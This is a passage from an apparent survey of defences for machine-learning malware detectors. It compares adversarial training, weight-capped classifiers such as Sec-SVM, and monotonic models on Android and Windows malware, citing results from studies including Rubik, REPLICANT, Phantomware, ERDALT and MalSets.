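Bostani and colleagues suspected that such results depend on the data, the features and the type of model, so they built a framework called Rubik to vary all three. In the November 2025 revision of the study, they trained more than 1,000 models and ran more than 3,000 evaluations. They used two collections of Android apps, DREBIN20 (about 150,000 apps) and APIGraph (about 323,000). From each they extracted the 10,000 most distinctive DREBIN features and the 379 RAMDA features. The classifiers were a neural network, a decision tree and a linear support vector machine.

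The adversarial training examples came from four attacks. PGD and JSMA may produce feature vectors that no real app could have, while PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid produce only realizable ones. JSMA changes the features that most influence the model's classification, and its examples fool the model by a smaller margin than PGD's. The tests used PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, with the same attack budget as in training.

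The table shows the robust accuracy of the neural networks on DREBIN20.

| Features | Budget | Attack used in training | Against PK-Greedy | Against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 50 | PK-Greedy | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| DREBIN | 50 | JSMA | 59.3% | 48.4% |
| DREBIN | 50 | PGD | 32.6% | 27.6% |
| DREBIN | 80 | EvadeDroid | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| DREBIN | 80 | JSMA | 36.3% | 50.9% |
| RAMDA | 90 | PK-Greedy | 63.2% | 31.0% |
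| RAMDA | 90 | JSMA | 47.8% | 61.0% |
| RAMDA | 50 | EvadeDroid | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| RAMDA | 50 | JSMA | 51.2% | 65.4% |

On DREBIN features, training on PK-Greedy examples gave good protection against PK-Greedy and almost none against EvadeDroid. Testing this network only with the attack used in training would have badly overestimated its robustness. Training on unrealistic JSMA examples protected against both attacks. Training on EvadeDroid examples was even less effective, stopping only 17.7% of EvadeDroid attacks.

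On RAMDA features, by contrast, EvadeDroid training gave the best protection in the table against both attacks. Training on realizable examples can therefore work much better or much worse than training on unrealizable ones, depending on the features. The budgets also differ, so the choice of training attack may not explain the whole gap between 86.0% and 63.2% on RAMDA features.

Bostani and colleagues describe these figures both as robust accuracy and as robust accuracy "gained from" adversarial training. If the figures are gains, the final detection rates are somewhat higher. The difference is probably small, because the researchers chose budgets at which the attacks were most successful.

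Training on realizable examples barely helped the other classifiers on DREBIN features. A linear model trained on PK-Greedy examples caught 9.7% of PK-Greedy attacks and 0.6% of EvadeDroid attacks. With PGD training instead, it caught 46.1% of PK-Greedy attacks and 49.0% of EvadeDroid attacks. The decision tree caught the most PK-Greedy attacks, 46.8%, after JSMA training, but no training method got it above 18% against EvadeDroid.

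Stronger training examples did not reliably make models more robust. Across 240 comparisons on DREBIN20, models trained with JSMA were more robust than those trained with PGD in exactly half. Increasing the share of altered malware in each batch was more dependable, often making the neural networks more robust with little loss of performance on unaltered samples. Raising the training budget on DREBIN features from 100 changes to as many as 800 brought little or no benefit and sometimes made the model worse.

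### The loss in clean performance

The next table gives F1 scores on unaltered apps from DREBIN20. The number after each model is the training budget.

| Model | Undefended | PGD training | JSMA training | PK-Greedy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, DREBIN features (50) | 88.9% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% |
| Decision tree, DREBIN features (70) | 81.4% | 79.4% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| Linear model, DREBIN features (100) | 86.1% | 72.6% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
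| Neural network, RAMDA features (90) | 82.8% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| Decision tree, RAMDA features (75) | 79.5% | 63.8% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Linear model, RAMDA features (25) | 71.3% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 70.9% |

The neural networks lost almost no clean performance. The linear model on DREBIN features gave up either clean performance or robustness. PGD training lowered its F1 by 13.5 points, and PK-Greedy training left it open to attack. Bostani and colleagues advise against adversarial training for linear models unless the budget is small or the training examples fool the model only narrowly.

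The linear model may also be less robust than it looks. After PGD training on RAMDA features it caught 74.9% of PK-Greedy attacks, more than the neural network trained on PK-Greedy examples, but its F1 score was only 51.8%. Bostani and colleagues label each app with whichever class scores higher and do not fix the false-positive rate, so the model could be catching more attacks because it flags more apps of every kind. Comparing the models at the same false-positive rate would show how much of the gain comes from robustness.

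### Training time

Training each model took 4 to 140 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and the whole study took more than six months. Even with the shortcut that cuts the time for a realizable example to about a second, a neural network trained on PK-Greedy examples needed about 15 hours per epoch (one pass through the training data). Testing every combination of settings would have required training 26,880 models.

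Adversarial training is also slow for detectors that read raw bytes. Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) set out to speed it up in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*.

### Why the results vary

Bostani and colleagues explain the differences mainly by feature overlap. Training protects a model if the examples alter the same features as a later attack. They counted how often training and attacks changed each feature, and found substantial overlap between EvadeDroid training on RAMDA features and both attacks. A small feature space makes overlap more likely because an attack can explore a larger share of it. EvadeDroid's search may also cover the space more evenly, since it does not follow the model's gradient.

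They attribute the loss in clean performance to unrealizable examples. Some of these fall in regions that no altered malware could reach but that benign apps might occupy. A model that learns to call these regions malicious will misclassify more benign apps. A neural network can bend its decision boundary around individual regions, but a linear model has to shift the whole boundary, which may undo what it learned from earlier examples.

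The overlap explanation is plausible, but it is based on comparisons of a few selected models. It still fits the data better than another common idea, that robust models have smoother decision boundaries. When the training budget for a decision tree rose from 50 to 55 and then to 60, its robust accuracy fell from 58.1% to 18.8% and then rose to 49.2%, while the measured roughness of its boundary hardly changed.

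These swings are also a reason for caution about individual figures. Bostani and colleagues fixed the random seed because repeating each run would have taken too long, and they acknowledge that even the F1 score of the same model can vary between runs. Large differences, such as 63.6% against 0.3%, are unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of a few points may be.

### Windows malware under drift

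A detector in use also has to cope with drift. Li and colleagues tested adversarial training on AdvDA, the image-based Windows detector mentioned earlier, which adapts to new malware every month. It learns from malware collected between March and May 2024, together with 500 labelled files from the latest month. With *D* as a measure of how easily a second network can tell old files from new ones, AdvDA minimises

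*L*(old files) + 0.5 × *L*(new files) + 0.02 × *D*(old files, new files).

The last term pushes the detector towards features that look alike in both periods, so what it learns from plentiful old files also applies to new ones. In the technique's name, adversarial domain adaptation, "adversarial" refers to the contest between the two networks, not to evasion.

Li and colleagues hardened the detector by continuing its training on altered files. One group of defences used projected gradient descent (PGD) to generate new examples in every round. The other retrained on stored programs that the MalGuise attack had altered until they evaded the undefended detector. In each group, some versions altered only the new files and others altered the old ones too. The researchers adapted each model on one month's files and tested it on the next month's, five times. Each month, 27% to 50% of the malware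 families had not appeared the month before.

The attack success rates below are averages over five months and three false-positive rates, from 0.5% to 2%. They cover only the common malware set. The larger PGD budget is four times the smaller one.

| Training | PGD success at the training budget | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
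| PGD, smaller budget, old and new files | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| PGD, larger budget, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% at both budgets | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% at both budgets | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Each kind of training worked against its own attack but did not reliably protect against the other. The apparent gain from 12.9% to 10.2% is much smaller than the variation between months, which had a standard deviation of 8.8 points for the undefended detector. Li and colleagues explain that PGD makes small changes to every pixel, while MalGuise changes a few places in the file, so their adversarial examples have little in common. The model trained against PGD at the smaller budget also lost most of its robustness at the larger one.

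Altering the old files as well as the new ones made PGD training more effective. At the smaller budget, PGD succeeded 3.2% of the time, compared with 28.6% when training altered only the new files. With MalGuise, altering the old files added little protection and more than halved detection of unaltered malware. Li and colleagues suggest that MalGuise's changes are specific to each program, so examples from old malware teach the model little about new malware. The training procedure may also have contributed to the drop in detection, because it replaced the old malware with altered versions. The study did not test training on a mixture of altered and unaltered old malware.

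Under attack by MalGuise, the estimated true-positive rate is about 61% with no defence, 66% after MalGuise training on new files, and 30% after MalGuise training on both. For the models trained on PGD it is about 57% and 52%, which is worse than no defence. Ranking by attack success rate alone would instead put the last defence in the table first. The true-positive estimates assume that the success rates also hold for malware outside the common set.

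The fall from 100% to 3.2% is less useful than it sounds, since PGD's altered images may not correspond to real programs. Against MalGuise, which produces actual programs, the best defence caught about five more files in every hundred. It added only about half an hour to each update and hardly affected clean performance.

### Training against a learned attack

The white-box version of the attack in *REPLICANT* (August 2026) uses reinforcement learning to find which changes to an Android app lower a detector's score. The study used it to harden seven classifiers that use DREBIN features over 15 rounds. In each round, the researchers trained a new attack to evade the current classifier, then retrained the classifier on every distinct evasive example found during the attack's training. With a fixed amount of attack training, the number of new examples collapsed after five rounds, so the researchers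 doubled the amount of training every five rounds.

For comparison, they hardened the same classifiers with APG, a version of the PK-Greedy attack. Both attacks could make the same changes to an app and differed only in how they chose among them.

| Attack used in training | Success of the learned attack | Success of APG | F1 in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80.4% |
| Learned attack | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8% |
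| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3% |

Training on the learned attack also protected against APG, but training on APG gave much less protection against the learned attack. *REPLICANT* attributes this difference to diversity. APG always picks the change that helps most, so it keeps returning to a small set, while an attack that is still learning tries many combinations. The learned attack also got more training as the rounds went on, so the comparison does not separate the effect of diversity from the effect of more training.

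Results varied widely between classifiers, which the averages do not show. After the classifiers were trained on the learned attack, APG succeeded 3.7% of the time against the random forest but 51.2% of the time against HCC, a neural network designed for continual updating. Training on APG had no effect on the linear support vector machine, which both attacks still evaded almost every time. The loss in clean performance also varied. Sec-SVM, the hardened version of DREBIN's classifier, fell from an F1 score of 78.7% to 60.8% after training on the learned attack.

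These results seem more encouraging than those of Bostani and colleagues, who found that PK-Greedy training on DREBIN features gave almost no protection against EvadeDroid. One likely reason is that EvadeDroid uses a different set of changes from PK-Greedy, whereas the two attacks in *REPLICANT* use the same set. It is easier to train a classifier to resist a new way of choosing among familiar changes than to resist unfamiliar ones.

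Another experiment in *REPLICANT* supports this reading. The researchers hardened the classifiers with only half of the available changes. The learned attack then succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker had the same half, and 91.3% of the time when the attacker had all of the changes. After APG training, the corresponding figures were 49.5% and 96.1%. Both defences thus lost most of their value once the attacker could use changes left out of training.

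The researchers simulated all these attacks on feature vectors, so the results leave out the broken apps that reduce a real attacker's success.

### Keeping a hardened Android detector up to date

*REPLICANT* also followed the classifiers over three years of new apps, using active learning to update them. Each month, the defender picks up to 400 apps the classifier is least certain about, has them labelled and retrains on them. The study also proposes a combined method, robust active learning, which runs one more round of attack on each month's new malware and adds the evasive examples to the update.

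| Method | F1 over three years | Success of the white-box attack | Success of the black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training, no updates | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates removed much of the robustness because the new data contained no adversarial examples. Adding them each month kept attack success rates below 1% with almost no loss in F1. A company that hardens a detector once and then updates it normally should therefore expect the protection to weaken.

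The rates below 1% are probably too optimistic, because the attacks in this experiment learned during the original training period and never adapted. They succeeded only 0.1% of the time against hardened classifiers that were not updated. The learned attack in the earlier test succeeded 9.9% of the time, probably because it trained against the hardened classifiers themselves. A real attacker could also keep learning, so robust active learning still needs a test against an attack that adapts every month.

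### Are generated evasions good training data?

*Phantomware* (October 2026) objects that evasive programs are an unreliable source of training data. It argues formally that a sample may have no evasive variant, as mentioned earlier, and that even if one exists, no fixed number of attempts guarantees finding it. A defender therefore cannot know in advance how many examples an attack will produce or how varied they will be. This matters most early in a malware campaign, when only a few samples are available.

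To test this, the study simulated new campaigns with 57 families of Windows malware. For each family in turn, MalConv was trained on five samples from that family and all the malware from the others, then tested on the family's ten most recent samples. It missed 60 of the 570 test samples, and the misses came from 23 families.

The study then ran 11 attacks on the five training samples from each family. One attack produced 2,443 of the 4,336 evasive files, while another produced only seven. No attack succeeded in every family. The number of examples also did not predict how much retraining on them improved detection. MalConv originally caught one in ten test samples from the Vflooder family. Retraining on five examples from one attack raised the score to ten out of ten, while retraining on 49 examples from another raised it only to four.

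These results support the warning against relying on a single attack, but the case against using several is weaker. Together, the 11 attacks produced at least one evasive version of 98.3% of the samples and covered every family. *Phantomware* states that the combined attacks yielded only 1.383 examples per real sample, but that is the average for a single attack. Combined, they yielded 4,336 examples from 285 samples, or about 15 per sample.

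The formal argument also applies more to retraining on stored evasions than to adversarial training. The min-max objective is defined by the altered version of each sample with the highest loss, whether or not that version evades the model. An attack that lowers the malware probability from 99% to 60% fails to evade a model with a 50% threshold, but its result is still a useful training example. If no evasive variant of a sample exists, the model is already robust on that sample.

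*Phantomware* works with the 128 numbers that MalConv calculates internally for each file instead of the programs themselves. It shifts the numbers for selected benign files in the direction that separates the target family from benign software, then uses the results as synthetic malware to retrain MalConv's final layer. With 50 synthetic examples per family, the retrained model caught 558 of 570 test samples, up from 510.

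Retraining on the evasive files from all 11 attacks worked about as well as retraining on the synthetic examples, except in five families where the synthetic examples did better. Their clearest advantage was speed. Preparing them took about six minutes per family, while running all the attacks took about 11 hours without any check that the altered programs still worked.

Both methods also increased false alarms. MalConv's false-positive rate was below 1% before retraining and between 1% and 8% after retraining on synthetic examples. With evasive files, the rate was slightly higher still on average and exceeded 10% in three families. Lowering the original model's threshold would also catch more malware and raise more false alarms, and the study does not report how many of the extra detections a lower threshold alone would have produced.

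The retrained model also caught 1,886 (96%) of 1,961 altered files that had evaded the original MalConv. The attacker in that test did not know about the retraining, so the result measures resistance to examples transferred from the original model, which is an easier test than an adaptive attack on the retrained one.

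## Restricting the features a detector relies on

Some defences restrict the features a detector relies on, whereas adversarial training lets it use any feature. The mildest, used in Sec-SVM, spreads the detector's weight more evenly over its features. A stricter one leaves out features that are easy to change. The strictest uses only features that an attacker can increase but not decrease, and pairs them with a monotonic classifier, whose malware score never falls when a feature value rises.

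### Sec-SVM

DREBIN's original classifier gives a few features very large weights, so an attacker can lower the score quickly by changing those features. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) trained Sec-SVM, the same kind of linear classifier but with every weight kept between a lower and an upper limit.

Changing one yes/no feature lowers a linear score by at most *W*, the largest weight ignoring signs, so an app that scores *m* above the threshold needs at least *m*/*W* changes to evade detection. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary classifier and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. At those weights, an app that scores 5 above the threshold needs at least two changes to evade the ordinary classifier and at least ten to evade Sec-SVM. The real gain may be smaller, because capping the weights can also lower the scores of malicious apps.

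Demontis and colleagues tested both classifiers on vectors of 10,000 features at a 1% false-positive rate. Under a white-box attack, the ordinary classifier's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes and Sec-SVM's after 15. They describe this as roughly a tenfold improvement, though these figures give a factor of 7.5. Sec-SVM caught only slightly less unaltered malware than the ordinary classifier. The number of changes needed depends on the data and the choice of features. *Adversarial Patterns* (Bhusal and Rastogi, 2022) reports a smaller demonstration on DREBIN data, in which it took 12 added features to halve a linear classifier's accuracy.

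Sec-SVM slows an attacker down but does not stop one who can make many changes. In a study by Herzog and colleagues, a white-box attack that could add up to 100 pieces of code per app succeeded on all the malware that Sec-SVM had detected, as it did against DREBIN. Without an attack, Sec-SVM had an F1 score of 26.9%, compared with 30.5% for DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues also measured a loss in performance without an attack, but they attribute part of it to their training procedure for Sec-SVM, which worked less well than the one they used for DREBIN.

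Demontis and colleagues chose the weight limits by simulating attacks. These limits were tighter for benign features than for malicious ones, so attacks on Sec-SVM tended to remove features instead of adding them. If the lower limit were zero, adding features could not reduce the score.

### Leaving out features that are easy to change

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, sorted the features of an earlier Windows detector by how easily an attacker could change them in each direction. The features came from VirusTotal reports, which cover both the file and its behaviour in a sandbox. They dropped features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They kept all or part of eight of the 13 categories, or about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

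Incer and colleagues had to redesign some features before they could use them. The earlier detector recorded who had digitally signed a program. An attacker can strip a signature from a file but cannot easily get one from a trusted company, so they instead recorded whether a trusted company's signature was missing, which an attacker can change only from no to yes. They also replaced the separate features for each packer (a tool that compresses or encrypts a program's contents) with one that records whether the program uses any packer, because an attacker could have turned off a separate feature by switching packers.

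The assumption about signatures does not always hold. A Microsoft blog post about its Defender antivirus describes malware authors who impersonated real businesses to obtain trusted certificates. Incer and colleagues accepted only well-known signers with at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data. This rule would exclude most such cases, but not a certificate stolen from an accepted signer.

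On Android, Demontis and colleagues tried a version of Sec-SVM that used only features from the manifest, because an attacker cannot remove a requested permission without disabling part of the app. This version caught significantly less unaltered malware. The competition that *DeepTrust* entered let defenders drop DREBIN features but not add other kinds.

Gimenez and colleagues doubt that dropping features is enough. An attacker can change almost any static feature by adding material to a program, so a detector that used only unchangeable features would have very few left. They propose keeping features that additions can only increase, and using a classifier for which an increase never helps the attacker.

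### How a monotonic score works

Suppose a detector counts three kinds of item in a program. Items *a* and *b* are more common in malware, and *c* is more common in benign software. An ordinary linear detector might calculate 2*a* + *b* − *c* and flag any program that scores 5 or more. A malicious program with *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0 scores 5. If its author adds one item of type *c*, the score drops to 4 and the program evades detection.

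A monotonic linear detector cannot have negative weights, so it might calculate 2*a* + *b* instead. The malicious program again scores 5. Adding items of type *c* now has no effect, and adding items of type *a* or *b* raises the score, so no addition can bring the program below the threshold.

The drawback is that a monotonic detector cannot use evidence that a program is benign. A harmless program with *a* = 3, *b* = 0 and *c* = 4 scores 2 on the ordinary detector but 6 on the monotonic one, which wrongly flags it. The defender can raise the threshold to avoid such false alarms, but the detector will then miss more malware.

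Non-negative weights protect a detector only if an attacker cannot lower the feature values. Suppose 10 of a program's 100 text strings are suspicious. A detector that scores programs by the number of suspicious strings gives this one a 10, and so does a detector that uses the percentage. If an attacker adds 100 harmless strings, the number stays at 10 but the percentage falls to 5. With a threshold of 8, the second detector now misses the program, although its only weight is positive. EMBER's byte statistics include proportions of this kind.

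### Monotonic models since 2018

Incer and colleagues trained monotonic boosted trees on their selected features, using VirusTotal scans from 2011 to 2014, and tested them on the 40,000 scans that followed each training period. Averaged over five periods, the monotonic trees caught 61.9% of malware at a 1.0% false-positive rate, while ordinary trees with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 points the cost of security. Since the ordinary trees also had twice as many features, the comparison does not show how much of the loss came from monotonicity itself.

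Most of the loss disappeared when a program was flagged if either type of classifier flagged it. The combination caught 73% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The monotonic classifier alone caught 56%, and an attacker could not hide that share by making the changes considered easy.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) constrained MalConv's weights to be non-negative in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. A white-box attacker who could only add an unused section to a file evaded the ordinary network with 95.4% of 1,000 malicious files, and the non-negative one with 0.6%. The constraint lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 94.1% to 89.4%, mainly because the network caught 88.8% of malware instead of 97.2%.

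Some files evaded the non-negative network, although in theory none should have. Fleshman and colleagues traced these evasions to the padding that MalConv places after the end of a short file. Padding slightly raised the network's malware score, probably because the malware in the training data tended to be smaller than the benign files. The added section replaced some of the padding, which lowered the score.

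*Mal2GCN* (2021) identifies a more general problem in MalConv's learned byte vectors. Byte values have no natural order from benign to malicious, so replacing padding with other bytes can lower the values passed to the rest of the network, which non-negative weights cannot prevent. The paper cites three later studies in which added content evaded the non-negative network.

*Mal2GCN* applies non-negative weights to counts of the system functions and text strings that each function in a program uses, along with a graph of which functions call which. Its robustness proof covers additions inside existing functions but not changes in the number of functions, because the detector averages over all of them.

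Other researchers tried to reduce the loss in accuracy. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018), Kouzemtchenko started with a fully non-negative network and then relaxed the restrictions. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) places a similar requirement on insertions, but only for malicious documents, whereas full monotonicity also covers benign files. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) makes the score monotonic only in selected features and limits the influence of others that an attacker can change cheaply.

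The idea also suits dynamic analysis. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, each new line in a program's execution log can only raise its score, so later harmless behaviour cannot clear a program that has already been flagged.

Microsoft added monotonic models to Defender in late 2018, citing the work of Incer and colleagues. The models run alongside ordinary classifiers, which catch more malware overall. Microsoft says one of its three monotonic models protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught. It gives neither a false-positive rate nor a total number of devices, so this figure shows that the model adds detections but not how accurate it is.

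### A proof for every allowed transformation

Incer and colleagues argued for robustness one feature at a time, and Gimenez and colleagues turned the idea into a general proof. They write *P* ≤ₘ *P*′ if the attacker's set of transformations *M* can turn program *P* into *P*′. Many pairs of programs are unrelated under this ordering because neither can become the other, and some are related in both directions because the attacker can undo the change.

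The proof has two premises:

1. No allowed transformation lowers a feature. If *P* ≤ₘ *P*′, then φ(*P*) ≤ φ(*P*′), meaning that every feature of *P*′ is at least as large as the same feature of *P*.
2. The classifier is monotonic. If *x* ≤ *x*′, then *h*(*x*) ≤ *h*(*x*′).

If the detector flags *P*, then *h*(φ(*P*)) ≥ τ. No feature decreases when the attacker turns *P* into *P*′ (the first premise), so the score does not decrease either (the second premise). Therefore *h*(φ(*P*′)) ≥ *h*(φ(*P*)) ≥ τ, and the detector also flags *P*′.

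The result holds for any number of transformations and any size of change, so it needs no perturbation budget. The defender can make the second premise true by constraining the classifier, but not the first, which is about what attackers can do to programs.

Gimenez and colleagues also argue the converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic classifier on suitably transformed features. They rank feature vectors by score, build new features that rise with the ranking, and show that a monotonic function of these reproduces the original score.

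Their proof has a gap because it assumes that allowed transformations never lower the score, while their definition of robustness requires only that a malicious verdict never becomes benign. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector can be robust even if a transformation lowers a program's score from 0.9 to 0.6. The converse still holds for verdicts. If the only new feature is a robust detector's own verdict (1 for malware, 0 for benign), no allowed transformation can lower it, and flagging programs with a value of 1 is monotonic.

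This version also shows why the converse is of limited practical use, since the new feature already gives the classification. The converse means that a defender who considers only monotonic classifiers rules out no robust detector, but it does not help find the right features.

### Tests on Windows malware

Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features whose values are hard to lower without a program's source code. These include the number of sections, the number of imported functions, and signs that someone has removed a signature. The researchers compared these features with the much larger EMBER feature set. The training data had 12,000 benign files and 12,000 malicious files from 120 families. The test data had 4,611 benign files and 55,000 malicious files from 550 other families.

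They measured clean performance as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. To measure robustness, they ran eight black-box attacks on each of 200 malicious files that the model detected, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The robustness figures below are the share of these files for which all eight attacks failed. This interpretation is based on the paper's discussion of its results, which contradicts its written definition.

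| Model | AUC, 40 features | Robustness, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |

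The choice of features mattered more than the choice of model. Even the nearest-neighbours model, which labels a file according to the most similar training files, went from 0% to 93.5%. Gimenez and colleagues consider the random forest with 40 features the best compromise.

The monotonic boosted trees resisted every attack but had an AUC 16 points lower than the ordinary ones, which let through only two files in 200. With such a small sample, even a perfect result is compatible with a true escape rate of about 1.5%. On measured robustness alone, the monotonic constraint therefore hardly justified the loss in AUC. However, its guarantee also covers longer and better-informed attacks, provided they use only transformations that satisfy the first premise. The random forest has no such guarantee, and 60 seconds is not much time for an attack.

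AUC is also a poor guide to performance in practice, because it covers all thresholds, including those with far too many false alarms. The results do not show how much malware each model would catch at a 1% false-positive rate.

On EMBER features, the monotonic models were less robust than the ordinary ones. The gap was only three files for boosted trees, which could be chance, but 21 files for neural networks. This is probably because the first premise fails for many EMBER features, which an attacker can lower by adding material, as in the example with percentages. A lower value may push an ordinary model's score up or down, but it can only lower a monotonic model's score or leave it unchanged, so the constraint can help the attacker.

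### Learning which features to keep

Choosing features by hand requires expert knowledge of what attackers can do. Gimenez and colleagues tried two automatic methods that learn from 1,033 adversarial examples and the original programs. The simpler method keeps only the features whose values never decreased between an original program and its adversarial version.

The other, ERDALT (Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation), can also combine features. If an attacker replaces a call to one system function with a call to an equivalent one, the first function's count falls by one and the second's rises by one. The first count is unsafe by itself, but the sum of the two does not change. ERDALT learns such weighted sums in its first layer, *L*, and passes them to a monotonic neural network.

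Let δ be the change in the features that one transformation causes. Training penalises the first layer whenever *L*(δ) is negative for an observed change. Since *L* is linear, a series of transformations has an effect equal to the sum of the separate effects:

*L*(φ(*P*′)) − *L*(φ(*P*)) = *L*(δ₁) + … + *L*(δₙ).

If every term is at least zero, the inputs to the monotonic network cannot decrease, and the detector is robust. This is guaranteed only if the number of possible changes is finite and the training data contains all of them. That is unrealistic when the features are proportions, because adding the same content changes the byte proportions of a small file more than those of a large one. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT only empirically robust.

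| Defence, on EMBER features | Model | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic feature selection | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| Automatic feature selection | Boosted trees | 93.8% | 100% |
| Automatic feature selection | Monotonic boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Random forest or boosted trees | 97.6% | About 95% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |

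The random forest with automatic feature selection beat ERDALT on both AUC and robustness, and had a slightly higher AUC than the random forest with hand-picked features. ERDALT improved on the ordinary neural network, which had an AUC of 91.6% and a robustness of 82.0%. Adding only the linear layer gave an AUC of 94.3% and a robustness of 91.0%, while adding only the monotonic constraint gave 87.4% and 71.5%. The constraint helped only after the linear layer had dealt with features whose values could fall, as would be expected from the proof.

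All the attacks used to test ERDALT came from one software package, which probably also supplied the training examples. Classifiers in *REPLICANT* lost most of their robustness when the attacker could use changes left out of training, and ERDALT has not yet been tested in a comparable way.

### A monotonic detector for Android

Herzog and colleagues (November 2026) reduced the loss in clean performance with a detector called MalSets. It uses a general text encoder to turn each of an app's DREBIN strings into a list of numbers, which a small network converts into 200 new values. MalSets then keeps the highest value at each of the 200 positions across all the app's strings. The app's score is a sum of these maxima, each multiplied by a non-negative weight.

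Adding a string can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the score cannot fall. Only the final sum needs the monotonic constraint, so the network that interprets individual strings can be trained without it. The table gives F1 scores over 30 months of new apps, with monthly updates and no attacks.

| Type of detector | Unconstrained | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, as in DREBIN | 30.5% | 23.6% |
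| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets design | 48.1% | 38.4% |

None of the five attacks evaded a monotonic detector, while the white-box attack succeeded at least 96% of the time against each unconstrained detector. The attacks could only add to an app, and the proof already rules out evasion by additions, so this result mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The F1 scores are more informative. The constraint lowered MalSets' F1 score by about a fifth, but MalSets still scored slightly higher than ordinary boosted trees.

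Part of the improvement comes from using every string as a feature. If a benign app contains every feature of a malicious one, a monotonic detector must give it at least as high a score, so it cannot flag the malware without also flagging the benign app. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affects 32% of malware when a detector uses only 10,000 selected features, and 3% when it uses all of them. A fixed list of features also becomes outdated, since 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had not appeared in the training year.

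The monotonic version's advantage over an unconstrained detector depends on how the unconstrained one learns. In another experiment, altered malware replaced the originals in the monthly updates. The unconstrained version of MalSets then had an F1 score of 36.7%, close to the monotonic version's 38.4%, because it learned from the altered apps that analysts labelled. When the attacker also tried to keep the detector's uncertainty about the apps too low to prompt analyst review, the unconstrained version's score fell to 30.3%, while the monotonic version's stayed at 38.4%.

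### If the attacker can remove features

Gimenez and colleagues justify their 40 features by assuming that the attacker lacks the source code, but malware writers have it. *Mal2GCN* argues that researchers should test detectors against attackers who edit source code, although its own attack only adds code and never removes any.

A monotonic detector offers no guarantee against removal. In the earlier example, the malicious program scored 5 with the formula 2*a* + *b*, and removing one item of type *a* would lower its score to 3. The defence then depends on whether the program still works without that item. Incer and colleagues point out that ransomware has to read and write a victim's files, so its author cannot simply remove those operations. They accept that an attacker may find another way to do the same thing, but expect this to take more effort.

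Some features are harder to remove than others. Demontis and colleagues consider permissions in an Android manifest practically impossible to remove, but an attacker can hide network addresses and some function calls in the code, at the risk of breaking the app. They also tested a commercial tool that disguises app code on about 1,500 malicious apps, using seven settings. It removed many code features but left the manifest mostly intact, and every classifier still caught at least 90% of the malware at a 1% false-positive rate. The tool is designed to protect legitimate apps from copying rather than to evade these detectors, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

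Packing is harder to handle because it can hide much of a program from static analysis. Fleshman and colleagues leave packing to dynamic analysis. The sandbox features that Incer and colleagues used should help, because a packed program still has to load functions and open files when it runs. But malware that detects a sandbox can stay inactive, which would lower the values of those features too.

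Herzog and colleagues consider only attacks that add features, and describe removing malicious features without breaking an app as an open problem. Fleshman and colleagues argue that a defence against additions is still valuable because it forces attackers to use methods that take more effort. That is reasonable, but neither study measures how much more effort those methods take.

### Feature dependencies on Android

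Defenders can also use the fact that an attacker cannot change every feature independently. DREBIN infers which permissions an app uses from the function calls in its code, so adding certain calls also adds the matching permission features. Renaming a component in the manifest requires a matching change in the code. A feature vector that breaks such a rule is not realizable, so a detector does not need to resist it.

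Adversarial training can account for these dependencies by generating only changes that preserve them. The 2021 paper *Adversarial Robustness with Nonuniform Perturbations* proposes a general version that shapes the changes according to the features' correlations and importance. In tests on malware, credit-risk and spam data, this gave better protection against realistic attacks than allowing equal changes to every feature.

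Correlations are an imperfect substitute for technical rules, however. Two Android features may usually occur together only because many developers use the same library, and an attacker could still change one without the other. A detector trained as if the two had to change together would be unprepared for that attack. Rules taken from the Android system are more reliable, but someone has to work them out for each set of features.

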